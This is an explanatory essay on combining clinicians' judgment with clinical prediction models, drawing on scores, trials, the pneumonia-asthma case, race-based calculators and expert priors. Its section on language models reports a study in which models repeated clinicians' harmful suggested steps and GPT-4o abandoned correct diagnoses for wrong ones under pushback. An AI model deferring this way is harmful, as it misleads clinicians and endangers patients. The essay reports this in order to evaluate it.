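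| Score | Points for the judgment | Highest total | Judgment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 3 | 12.5 | 24% |
| Palliative Prognostic | up to 8.5 | 17.5 | up to 49% |

The judgment determines the result more often than these shares suggest. In the Wells score, it determines whether a patient gets a scan or a blood test whenever the other items add up to between 1.5 and 4 points. The palliative score puts patients with more than 11 points in the group with the worst outlook. A prediction of 11 or 12 weeks earns only 2 points, which is too few to pass 11 even with the highest score on every other item. A patient can therefore enter that group only if the doctor predicts ten weeks or less.

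The revised Geneva score, which also estimates the risk of pulmonary embolism, has no item for the doctor's judgment. Penaloza and colleagues (2013) compared it with the Wells score in 1,038 emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.66 for the revised Geneva score and 0.71 for the Wells score. The scores differ in other items too, so the missing judgment may not explain the whole gap. The doctors' overall estimates did better than either score, with an AUC of 0.81. Reducing a graded estimate to a yes-or-no item probably discards much of what the doctor has noticed.

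A model can match clinicians' accuracy without using their estimate as an input. The PiPS2 study (2021) followed more than 1,800 patients with incurable cancer in British palliative care. It compared a prognostic model based on symptoms and blood tests with an estimate agreed by the patient's health professionals. Both predicted whether the patient would live for days, weeks or months, and each was right about six times in ten. The model still includes some judgment, because one of its inputs is a seven-point rating of the patient's general health. Adding the clinicians' estimate might still improve the model, since the two may be right about different patients.

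Few developers can test a clinician's judgment as a model input using ordinary records. Lee explains in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?* (2020) that clinicians outside medical imaging rarely write down what they expect to happen to a patient, and that collecting such predictions adds to their workload. But records do contain plenty of indirect evidence of what clinicians were thinking.

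### What test orders reveal

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call data "clinician-initiated" if they exist because a clinician decided to do something, such as order an unusual test. The test result is not clinician-initiated, because it depends on the patient's body. The order can be more informative than the result. The researchers cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual time had worse three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts in general. Presumably a clinician was worried enough about these patients to order the test in the middle of the night.

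The first-day billing charges in their models list tests and treatments but none of the results. The researchers compared the models' AUCs with the best published figures for models that used full medical records:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

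The gap is considerable for deaths, though Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call it modest. The charges model ranked 11% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the published models. But the charges model was at a disadvantage because it had less data. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it used only half an hour of charges, while the published models used a full 24 hours of data. The comparison is also rough because the published models used data from different patients at two hospitals.

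A model that relies on data reflecting a clinician's judgment may only repeat what the clinician already suspects. When a doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, the model can raise the patient's predicted risk because patients who get this test often have heart attacks. The doctor learns nothing from this increase, and it can even be misleading. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still predicts a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

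Using a doctor's test order as an input differs from the leak in the first head-injury model, where the notes already contained the diagnosis. A blood culture that a doctor ordered at three o'clock is a legitimate input at four, but a model that depends on it cannot warn anyone at two, before the doctor became suspicious. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should test a model separately on the period before clinicians first reacted.

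In one test, an early version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Without the predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The updated version's AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. These drops do not measure exactly how much the models depend on clinicians, because leaving out the later predictions also changes the mix of patients. The cutoff also does not remove all traces of judgment, since a worried nurse may check a patient more often before anyone orders a test.

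### Reading nurses' concern from their charting

A model that repeats a clinician's suspicion can be useful if it reaches a different clinician. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much, but they may struggle to justify that concern to a doctor, and few colleagues read the comments they write. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021) notes that a nurse could circle a worrying value in red on a paper chart, but electronic records have no equally visible signal.

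A team led by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University built a warning system called CONCERN. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it looks for signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, including how often and when they make assessments. Nurses do not have to explain their concern or even intend to report it. Every hour, the system gives each patient a green, yellow or red score that the whole care team can see.

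The team tested CONCERN in a year-long trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, that randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems rather than individual patients. Staff in half of the units saw the scores. In the other half, the system ran without showing them to staff (Veeva, *CONCERN Clinical Decision Support CDS System*).

| | Scores shown | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
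| General units | 28 | 25 |
| Intensive care units | 9 | 12 |
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths in the hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |

NEJM Clinician calculates the difference as one fewer death per 250 patients. The usual-care group had more intensive care units, which may account for part of the raw difference. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Patient Safety Solutions also reports a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and an 11.2% shorter stay, though its adjusted length-of-stay ratio of 0.91 corresponds to a reduction of about 9%.

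Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* presents this as a good result, because staff who notice deterioration earlier will move patients sooner. That is plausible, given that fewer patients died, but the published plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes the system was supposed to reduce. A later analysis of 1,013 such transfers found lower mortality among patients who came from general units with CONCERN. Earlier transfers could explain this, but so could transferring patients who were less ill.

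The mortality result is strong evidence for showing staff the scores. But the staff also received training and a new display that drew attention to patients at risk, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the charting patterns. A trial in which the other units received an equally prominent score based on vital signs would have separated these effects.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, looked at prediction alone. They used records from 63,285 intensive care patients, of whom 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. Staff had recorded the heart rate of these patients 37.5 times on average, compared with 24.7 times for the others. The models used data from 36 to 12 hours before the event or discharge:

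| Inputs | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (standard score) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of charting | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Charting frequency, without any measured values, predicted deterioration about as well as the vital signs did. Its added value over the vital signs is less clear. Wan and colleagues fitted the combined model to their data but used the vital-signs score with its standard points and a fixed threshold, so part of the combined model's gain may come from the fitting. In intensive care, frequent charting may also reflect a protocol rather than a nurse's concern, for instance when a patient receives a drug that requires regular blood pressure checks.

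### Testing whether clinicians know something extra

Comparing a clinician's accuracy with a model's does not show whether the clinician has information that the model lacks. A doctor might notice something important about a few patients and still make more mistakes overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that separates the two questions. If $X$ is the set of features available to a model, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat Y$ the clinician's prediction, the test looks for evidence against

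$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

which means that among patients with the same features, the clinician's predictions are unrelated to what happens.

Suppose two patients have identical features $X$. The doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who stays well. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would make both wrong. If the doctor had no extra information, a swap would be as likely to correct two mistakes as to create them. The test takes many such pairs of patients, randomly swaps the decisions within each pair, counts the errors, and repeats the swapping and counting many times. If the real decisions almost always have fewer errors than the shuffled ones, the doctor must be using information outside $X$.

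Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The usual aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine features such as blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. About 42% of the patients had an outcome that justified admission, meaning they needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or returned to the hospital after being sent home.

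| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Simple cutoffs were correct more often than the doctors, who admitted many patients to avoid missing a dangerous bleed. Yet the doctors passed the test easily. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in 2, and made no difference in the rest. If a swap were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 18 billion trials.

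So no model that uses only those nine features can capture everything the doctors used. The information it misses need not be tacit judgment. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine features. A developer could add them to the model if the record lists them. The decision to admit a patient can also influence the outcome, since a patient in the hospital is more likely to get an urgent procedure. The researchers think this is a minor problem here, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because they counted patients who came back.

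Identical patients are rare when a model has dozens of features. In a follow-up, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore group patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, even if their features differ. For the bleeding patients, they chose small decision trees and ended up with seven groups. Within each group $k$, they fitted a line to the doctors' decisions:

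$$\text{predicted outcome} = a_k + b_k \hat Y$$

This gives the judgment a separate weight in each group. In groups where doctors' judgment adds no information, $b_k$ is about zero and the model predicts the group's average.

The doctors' decisions still carried information within the groups, but using them reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could be due to chance. The improvement may have been small partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone, so an "admit" decision does little to distinguish one patient from another.

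The information may be more valuable if doctors concentrate on the patients for whom it matters most. Alur and colleagues describe a policy that leaves one of seven patient groups to the doctors and makes the same decision for everyone within each of the other six. This automates 86% of decisions. Per 1,000 patients, it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more patients who needed care. Its sensitivity of 97.4% is below the 99% that guidelines expect. They picked this example from over 2,000 possible policies after seeing the results on the test patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

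### Giving a language model the clinician's reasoning

A clinician who consults a language model can type in a provisional diagnosis, the reasons for it and a plan. This is the most detailed form of judgment a model can receive, but no regression has estimated how much weight to give it, so the language model has to infer that from the conversation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect of clinician input with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 variants of eight models, which mostly differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant first received the case alone and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list either came from an expert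 and included the correct diagnosis, or omitted the correct diagnosis and gave next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

The expert's input raised the share of answers that contained the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every variant improved. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while the share for Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning did not fall.

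Clinicians had sorted the misleading next steps by how much harm they could do. The researchers ran each case 20 times and counted how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged over all 21 variants:

| Possible harm | Repeated at least once | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

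The last row is based on only 27 potentially fatal steps, a count inferred from the reported percentages. One remedy, suggested by the second column, is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in most runs. This filter kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps.

Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician dispute the model's diagnosis. A good adviser would change its diagnosis only when the clinician's argument was correct. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the correct one, but it also switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time when the clinician argued for that. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their diagnoses much less often, after about 27% of correct arguments and 6% to 7% of wrong ones. These models were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing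 correct arguments from wrong ones.

In three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored the accuracy lost to misleading input without reducing the benefit of expert input. This is useful, but it makes an opinion's influence depend partly on how sure the clinician sounds, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An inexperienced doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis, for example, would not add the statement.

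### How the judgment can change

A score or regression gives a judgment a single weight, averaged over the clinicians in the training data. The judgment item in the Wells score adds 3 points whether the doctor has treated lung clots for twenty years or two months. In *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026), six doctors predicted the results of sinus surgery for the same 30 patients and got between 20 and 25 right, though with so few patients, some of that spread is chance. The panel's combined answer was right for 23, and predicting the more common result every time would have done equally well. A model could give each clinician a separate weight, but most clinicians would have too few recorded judgments to estimate one reliably.

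Training can correct for a bias that affects all patients equally, such as a habit of predicting survival times twice as long as patients really live, but it can correct for a bias against one group only if the model has a feature that identifies the group. If doctors are slower to suspect a clot in younger women, for example, those women lose 3 points in the Wells score regardless of their actual risk.

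The model may also change the judgment it uses as an input. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who sees an unexpectedly high risk and orders extra tests to find out why. Such orders showed a doctor's worry in the training data, but now they may only show that the doctor has seen the prediction. The model still counts them as a sign of danger and may raise its predicted risk further. The same could happen with CONCERN if a red score leads nurses to check a patient more often. The trial included any such effect during its first year, but charting habits may continue to change afterward. New monitors that record vital signs automatically would also change the charting data, even if nurses were no more worried than before.

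Explicit judgments have a similar problem. A doctor who has already decided to order a scan can tick the Wells item to get the score above 4. And if doctors see a model's prediction before entering their own opinion, that opinion may partly repeat the prediction, so the model counts the same evidence twice. Hospitals can reduce this double counting by asking for the opinion first. Lopez and colleagues recommend the opposite order for a language model that defers too easily to clinicians, in which the model lists its own diagnoses before it sees the clinician's.

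## When expert belief should override the data, and when it should not

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their main data set covered 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. One of their programs learned if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for the rest.

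*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pattern in hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

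The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma error in a network, but they chose logistic regression because nobody could inspect a network for other errors of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues later found more such errors when they trained a generalized additive model on the 14,199 patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. The rule program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s had noticed those errors.

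Caruana and colleagues don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care, and other causes may have contributed. Doctors may admit people with asthma while their pneumonia is still mild, which would make the asthma patients in hospital records less ill on admission. Asthma medicine may also help. Manfra, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with improved outcome of inhaled corticosteroid use in COVID-19*, note that people with asthma seemed less prone to bad outcomes from covid-19, and that some data suggest inhaled steroids protect them. The cause matters because a patient sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but could keep using an inhaler. The hospital records cannot show which cause was responsible, since they include nobody who was treated at home.

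### Risk under current care and risk without treatment

A model trained on hospital records estimates the risk of death under the care that patients received. If $x$ stands for a patient's features and $T$ for the treatment, this risk is

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_t P(T=t\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,\,T=t)$$

A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk without hospital treatment, which can differ from the risk under current care. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 6% die, and the rest go to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. Their risk under current care is $0.9\times 6\% + 0.1\times 15\% = 6.9\%$, well below the average of 11%. If 20% of the same patients would die at home, a model that predicts 6.9% under current care and a doctor who estimates 20% without hospital treatment are both right.

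In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, the Pittsburgh researchers Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) acknowledge that their approach assumes a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this by sending patients home at random would have been unethical, so they suggested randomizing clinicians to work with or without the model's advice.

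The correct estimate depends on how the hospital will use it. A manager forecasting next winter's pneumonia deaths needs the risk under current care, so changing the asthma effect would make the forecast worse. A hospital deciding which patients to send home has to remove the effect, but the records do not contain a replacement. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting it to zero or changing it to an increase in risk. Zero would mean that asthma makes no difference to risk, which few doctors believe, and the size of an increase would have to come from other data or from experts.

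Adding treatment to the model as a feature does not solve the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a New Zealand model that predicts an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medicine. If only the entry for the medicine is changed to "no", her predicted risk falls to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop taking it. Doctors had probably prescribed the medicine to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk but was not included in the model.

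Training only on treated patients has the same weakness. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet 11 aimed mainly to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Expert opinion is one source for the missing number, but better sources sometimes exist. A randomized trial directly compares outcomes with and without a treatment, though trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Van Geloven and colleagues also recommend statistical methods that estimate the effect of treatment from ordinary records. These methods require assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others, which clinicians are well placed to judge.

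### Accurate models that cause harm

Even a model whose predictions come true can lead doctors to treat the wrong patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

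Some invented numbers show why the usual test would miss this. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor, and radiotherapy helps only against the fast-growing kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet it raises the AUC because withholding treatment widens the difference between the two groups. A team that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

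Calibration does reveal that something has changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of these patients now survive. But calibration also worsens when a model helps patients. If doctors use a risk score to decide who needs a statin, and the statins work, fewer of the treated patients will have heart attacks than the score predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction must have either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

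The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. For that case, the 2023 preprint has a table that shows whether a model did harm, given the old treatment policy, the new one and the change in AUC. In practice, other things change at the same time, so the researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model, much like the CONCERN trial. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions another safeguard, which is to keep a group of patients whose treatment does not follow the model's recommendations. Their records stay free of the model's influence, but if the model is good, these patients miss its benefits.

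In the radiotherapy example, an oncologist who knows that fast-growing tumors respond to radiation should object to the policy even though every prediction was accurate. The oncologist could not express that objection through any of the methods for correcting a survival model, because it concerns the effect of treatment, which the model does not estimate. The model already satisfies the constraint that faster growth means worse survival, and the oncologist agrees with that constraint.

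The example also contains the mistaken belief that patients with a poor prognosis have the least to gain from treatment. Real doctors reason this way too. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### When experts are the source of the error

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, and the grade can influence who is offered surgery. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Emma Pierson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the grades were missing something inside the knee. The team trained a neural network to use the X-ray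 alone to predict how much pain patients reported.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that the network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures. It was still a weak predictor, explaining about 16% of the variation in pain compared with about 10% for the grades.

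Developers often train image models to reproduce radiologists' grades. Such a network would probably have learned to miss the same features of the knee that radiologists miss, and an expert reviewing its output would have seen nothing wrong. Part of the result could have another explanation. Later research showed that neural networks can recognize a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, so a network might predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any more damage. Comparing the network with the grades among Black patients alone would guard against this.

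#### Race in calculators for kidneys and childbirth

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. An equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies behind it, Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine, and many experts attributed this to greater muscle mass. Little evidence supported that explanation, but it made an average difference between groups look like a biological fact about each patient.

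The multiplier delayed when some Black patients could start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant. American patients can start once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, but a Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got $18\times 1.159\approx 20.9$ and did not yet qualify. After the transplant system abandoned the multiplier, hospitals recalculated waiting times, and by early 2024 more than 14,000 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time.

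Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the options in 4,050 people whose kidney function had been measured directly. The median errors, in the usual units (ml/min per 1.73 m²), were:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
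| 2009, multiplier ignored | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race from the creatinine-based estimate of kidney function replaced an overestimate for Black patients with an underestimate of about the same size, and made the estimates for everyone else worse. The case for the change rests on the harm of treating kidney disease too late and on objections to using race as a stand-in for biology. Measuring cystatin C, a protein in the blood, along with creatinine reduces the errors without using race. The muscle explanation may have delayed that solution by making the race multiplier seem good enough.

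Removing race was easier for a 2007 calculator that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a cesarean. For a 30-year-old with a BMI of 25, no earlier vaginal birth, and a first cesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the formula gave a 75% chance if she was white and 60% if she was Black or Hispanic. A version published in 2021 leaves out race and ethnicity, and its AUC is about 0.75, the same as before.

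The old race terms described outcomes under existing care. A vaginal birth depends partly on when the doctor stops waiting and operates, so the lower success rates among Black and Hispanic women may have reflected how doctors treated them. If a low prediction then led a doctor to advise against trying, fewer of these women would have had vaginal births, and the records would have appeared to confirm the formula.

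#### Doctors' optimism about survival

Expert error is easier to see in doctors' predictions of how long dying patients will live, because the outcome is soon known. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors, including oncologists, to predict the survival of 468 patients entering hospice care in Chicago. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Doctors who had known the patient longer tended to be less accurate.

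Paul Glare and colleagues (2003) pooled eight studies in *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients*. The doctors' median prediction was 42 days, but the median survival was 29. Patients with longer predictions still tended to live longer, with a rank correlation of 0.60, so the doctors could roughly predict the order of deaths but not their timing. An elicited prior for survival time would build the doctors' optimism into the model, whereas a score that uses their prediction as an input, like the Palliative Prognostic Score, can correct for it.

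### Measuring the conflict

When an expert's belief takes the form of an elicited prior, a developer can calculate how badly it disagrees with the data. If the prior has mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and the data give an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, the size of the conflict is

$$z=\frac{|b-m_0|}{\sqrt{s_0^2+s^2}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, which accounts for uncertainty in both the prior and the data. A large $z$ indicates prior-data conflict, meaning that the data would be surprising if the prior were right.

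The experts in the earlier example expected a symptom to double the odds of death, a log odds ratio of 0.693 with a standard deviation of 0.261. The hospital's records gave −0.223 with a standard error of 0.40. The gap of 0.916 is 1.92 times its standard error, which combines both uncertainties. If the prior were right, a gap at least this large would occur about 5.5% of the time. With ten times as many patients and the same estimate, the gap would be about 3.2 times its standard error, and one at least that large would occur about 0.16% of the time.

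The smaller conflict could be due to chance. A developer can reasonably combine the two sources, report the result with and without the prior, and collect more data. When the sources differ by 3.2 standard errors, averaging them makes little sense, because the combined odds ratio of 0.95 would suggest that the symptom hardly matters, which neither the experts nor the records support. The developer should find out why the experts and the records disagree before using either.

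This check depends heavily on how sure the experts said they were. If their interval had been twice as wide on the log scale, the larger data set would have produced a gap of only 1.7 standard errors. Experts who give wide intervals rarely conflict with the data, so passing the check is weak evidence that they are right.

A robust mixture prior prepares for a conflict in advance. It gives the experts' distribution a weight $w$ and a much wider distribution the rest:

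$$p(\beta)=w\,N(m_0,\,s_0^2)+(1-w)\,N(0,\,v^2)$$

Here $N$ is a normal distribution, described by its mean and variance. Once the data arrive, Bayes' rule changes the weight to

$$w'=\frac{w\,q_1}{w\,q_1+(1-w)\,q_2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ measure how well each distribution predicted the estimate $b$. They are the heights at $b$ of normal curves with means $m_0$ and 0 and variances $s_0^2+s^2$ and $v^2+s^2$. Starting with 80% of the weight on the experts and $v=1$ gives:

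| | Original data | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, in standard errors | 1.92 | 3.2 |
| Weight left on the experts | 59% | 9% |
| Odds ratio, experts' prior alone | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| Odds ratio, mixture prior | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio, data alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The mixture gives weight to expert belief when data are scarce and largely drops it when the data clearly disagree. This is right if the records are sound and concern the same question, but it would be a mistake in the asthma case. With enough hospital records, the weight on a doctor's belief that asthma is dangerous would fall toward zero, because the calculation cannot account for the intensive care that lowered the death rate.

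A developer who suspects such a bias can account for it by replacing $s^2$ with $s^2+\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the possible bias. More patients reduce $s$ but do not change $\tau$. If $\tau=0.5$, the bias could plausibly multiply the odds ratio by up to about 2.7 in either direction. The larger data set would then be only 1.6 standard errors from the experts' prior, and the combined odds ratio would be 1.66. Even with unlimited records, the combined odds ratio would not fall below 1.64 as long as the estimate from the data stayed at 0.80. The result now depends mostly on $\tau$, which someone has to choose from knowledge of how the hospital treats patients and keeps its records.

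### Six tests for a disagreement

No formula can decide whether clinicians or records deserve more trust, but the cases suggest what to check and in what order:

| Test | Favors the clinicians | Favors the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do both answer the same question? | The model will guide a treatment that shaped the recorded outcomes | The decision will not alter the outcome, or a trial has measured the effect |
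| 2. Are there enough similar patients? | Few in the records, but a well-understood mechanism | Many, across the whole range |
| 3. Do the records have known faults? | A fault explains the pattern | The pattern remains after correction |
| 4. Do experts agree, and have they been right before? | Both | They disagree, or have a known bias |
| 5. What do outside data show? | The pattern disappears elsewhere | It recurs where care and records differ |
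| 6. What does each error cost? | Ignoring the clinicians risks the greater harm | Following them risks the greater harm |

The question comes first because the other tests can mislead without it. The asthma rule would have held up across thousands of patients, in clean records and at a second hospital with the same practices.

*Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) turns the second test into a method. The researchers estimate how well the training data represent each new case, and give the expert's judgment more weight when the match is poor. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a company will win a contract. It was over 90% accurate, but its training data included no very high prices, and at those prices its predictions no longer followed the salespeople's view that a higher price lowers the chance of winning.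 Their measure of success counts agreement with the experts as a merit in itself, so it cannot show that the experts were right. Clinicians may also have little experience where data are scarce. Most doctors, for example, will have seen few men with high-grade prostate cancer and a low PSA.

It is better to repair faulty records than to override them. The low coma scores of patients with breathing tubes were one example, and the pneumonia data contain another. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Caruana and colleagues found a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients and no recorded rate between 40 and 120. Expert opinion about heart rate could not show which of those zeros were normal values and which were missing.

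The fourth test needs actual results, because confidence and seniority are poor guides to accuracy. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) asked four hospital doctors to predict which of 100 sepsis patients would die within 31 days. The doctors had an AUC of 0.74 and the model 0.85. Agreement between the doctors was moderate at best, with kappa values of 0.46 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only 13 of the patients died, so the model's advantage is uncertain, and the doctors worked from records without seeing the patients. Still, the result gives little reason to let these doctors overrule the model on such cases. Agreement between doctors is not enough to justify an override, because doctors who trained together can share a mistake. The intensive care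 clinicians may have done so when they overrated the danger of old age.

Outside data are most useful when they bear directly on the disputed belief. The registry studies of men with low PSA provide much more evidence about the PSA rule than the test that reversed all nine rules at once does.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, show how much the weighting of errors can matter. They trained a rule-based pneumonia program with different penalties for calling a patient low-risk who then died. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, 89.9% of its predictions were correct, but it called nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 patients who died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, only 44.6% were correct, but 15 of the 1,521 patients it called low-risk died, or about 1%.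 The clinicians preferred this less accurate model because that was the death rate they wanted among patients called low-risk.

The consequences of a wrong prediction should usually change the threshold for action, not the predicted risk. If a developer raises a patient's predicted risk from 5% to 10% to make doctors more careful, other people will read 10% as the patient's actual risk, unaware that it includes the developer's preference for caution.

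#### The tests applied to asthma and knee pain

The asthma rule fails the first test, because the hospital would use the model to withhold the care that produced the low death rate. The second and third tests do not change that result. There were plenty of patients, and the deaths were probably recorded correctly. Doctors broadly agree that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, though nobody had measured how well doctors predict deaths at home. A related study had collected records of patients treated at home as well as in the hospital, which might have helped, but the researchers had not yet tested their models on those records. Wrongly sending a patient home could be fatal, while wrongly admitting one wastes money and causes a few days of discomfort. Clinicians should therefore override the rule for this decision. Since nobody knows the correct size of the asthma effect, the safest version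 of the model would refer patients with asthma to a doctor and make no recommendation about sending them home.

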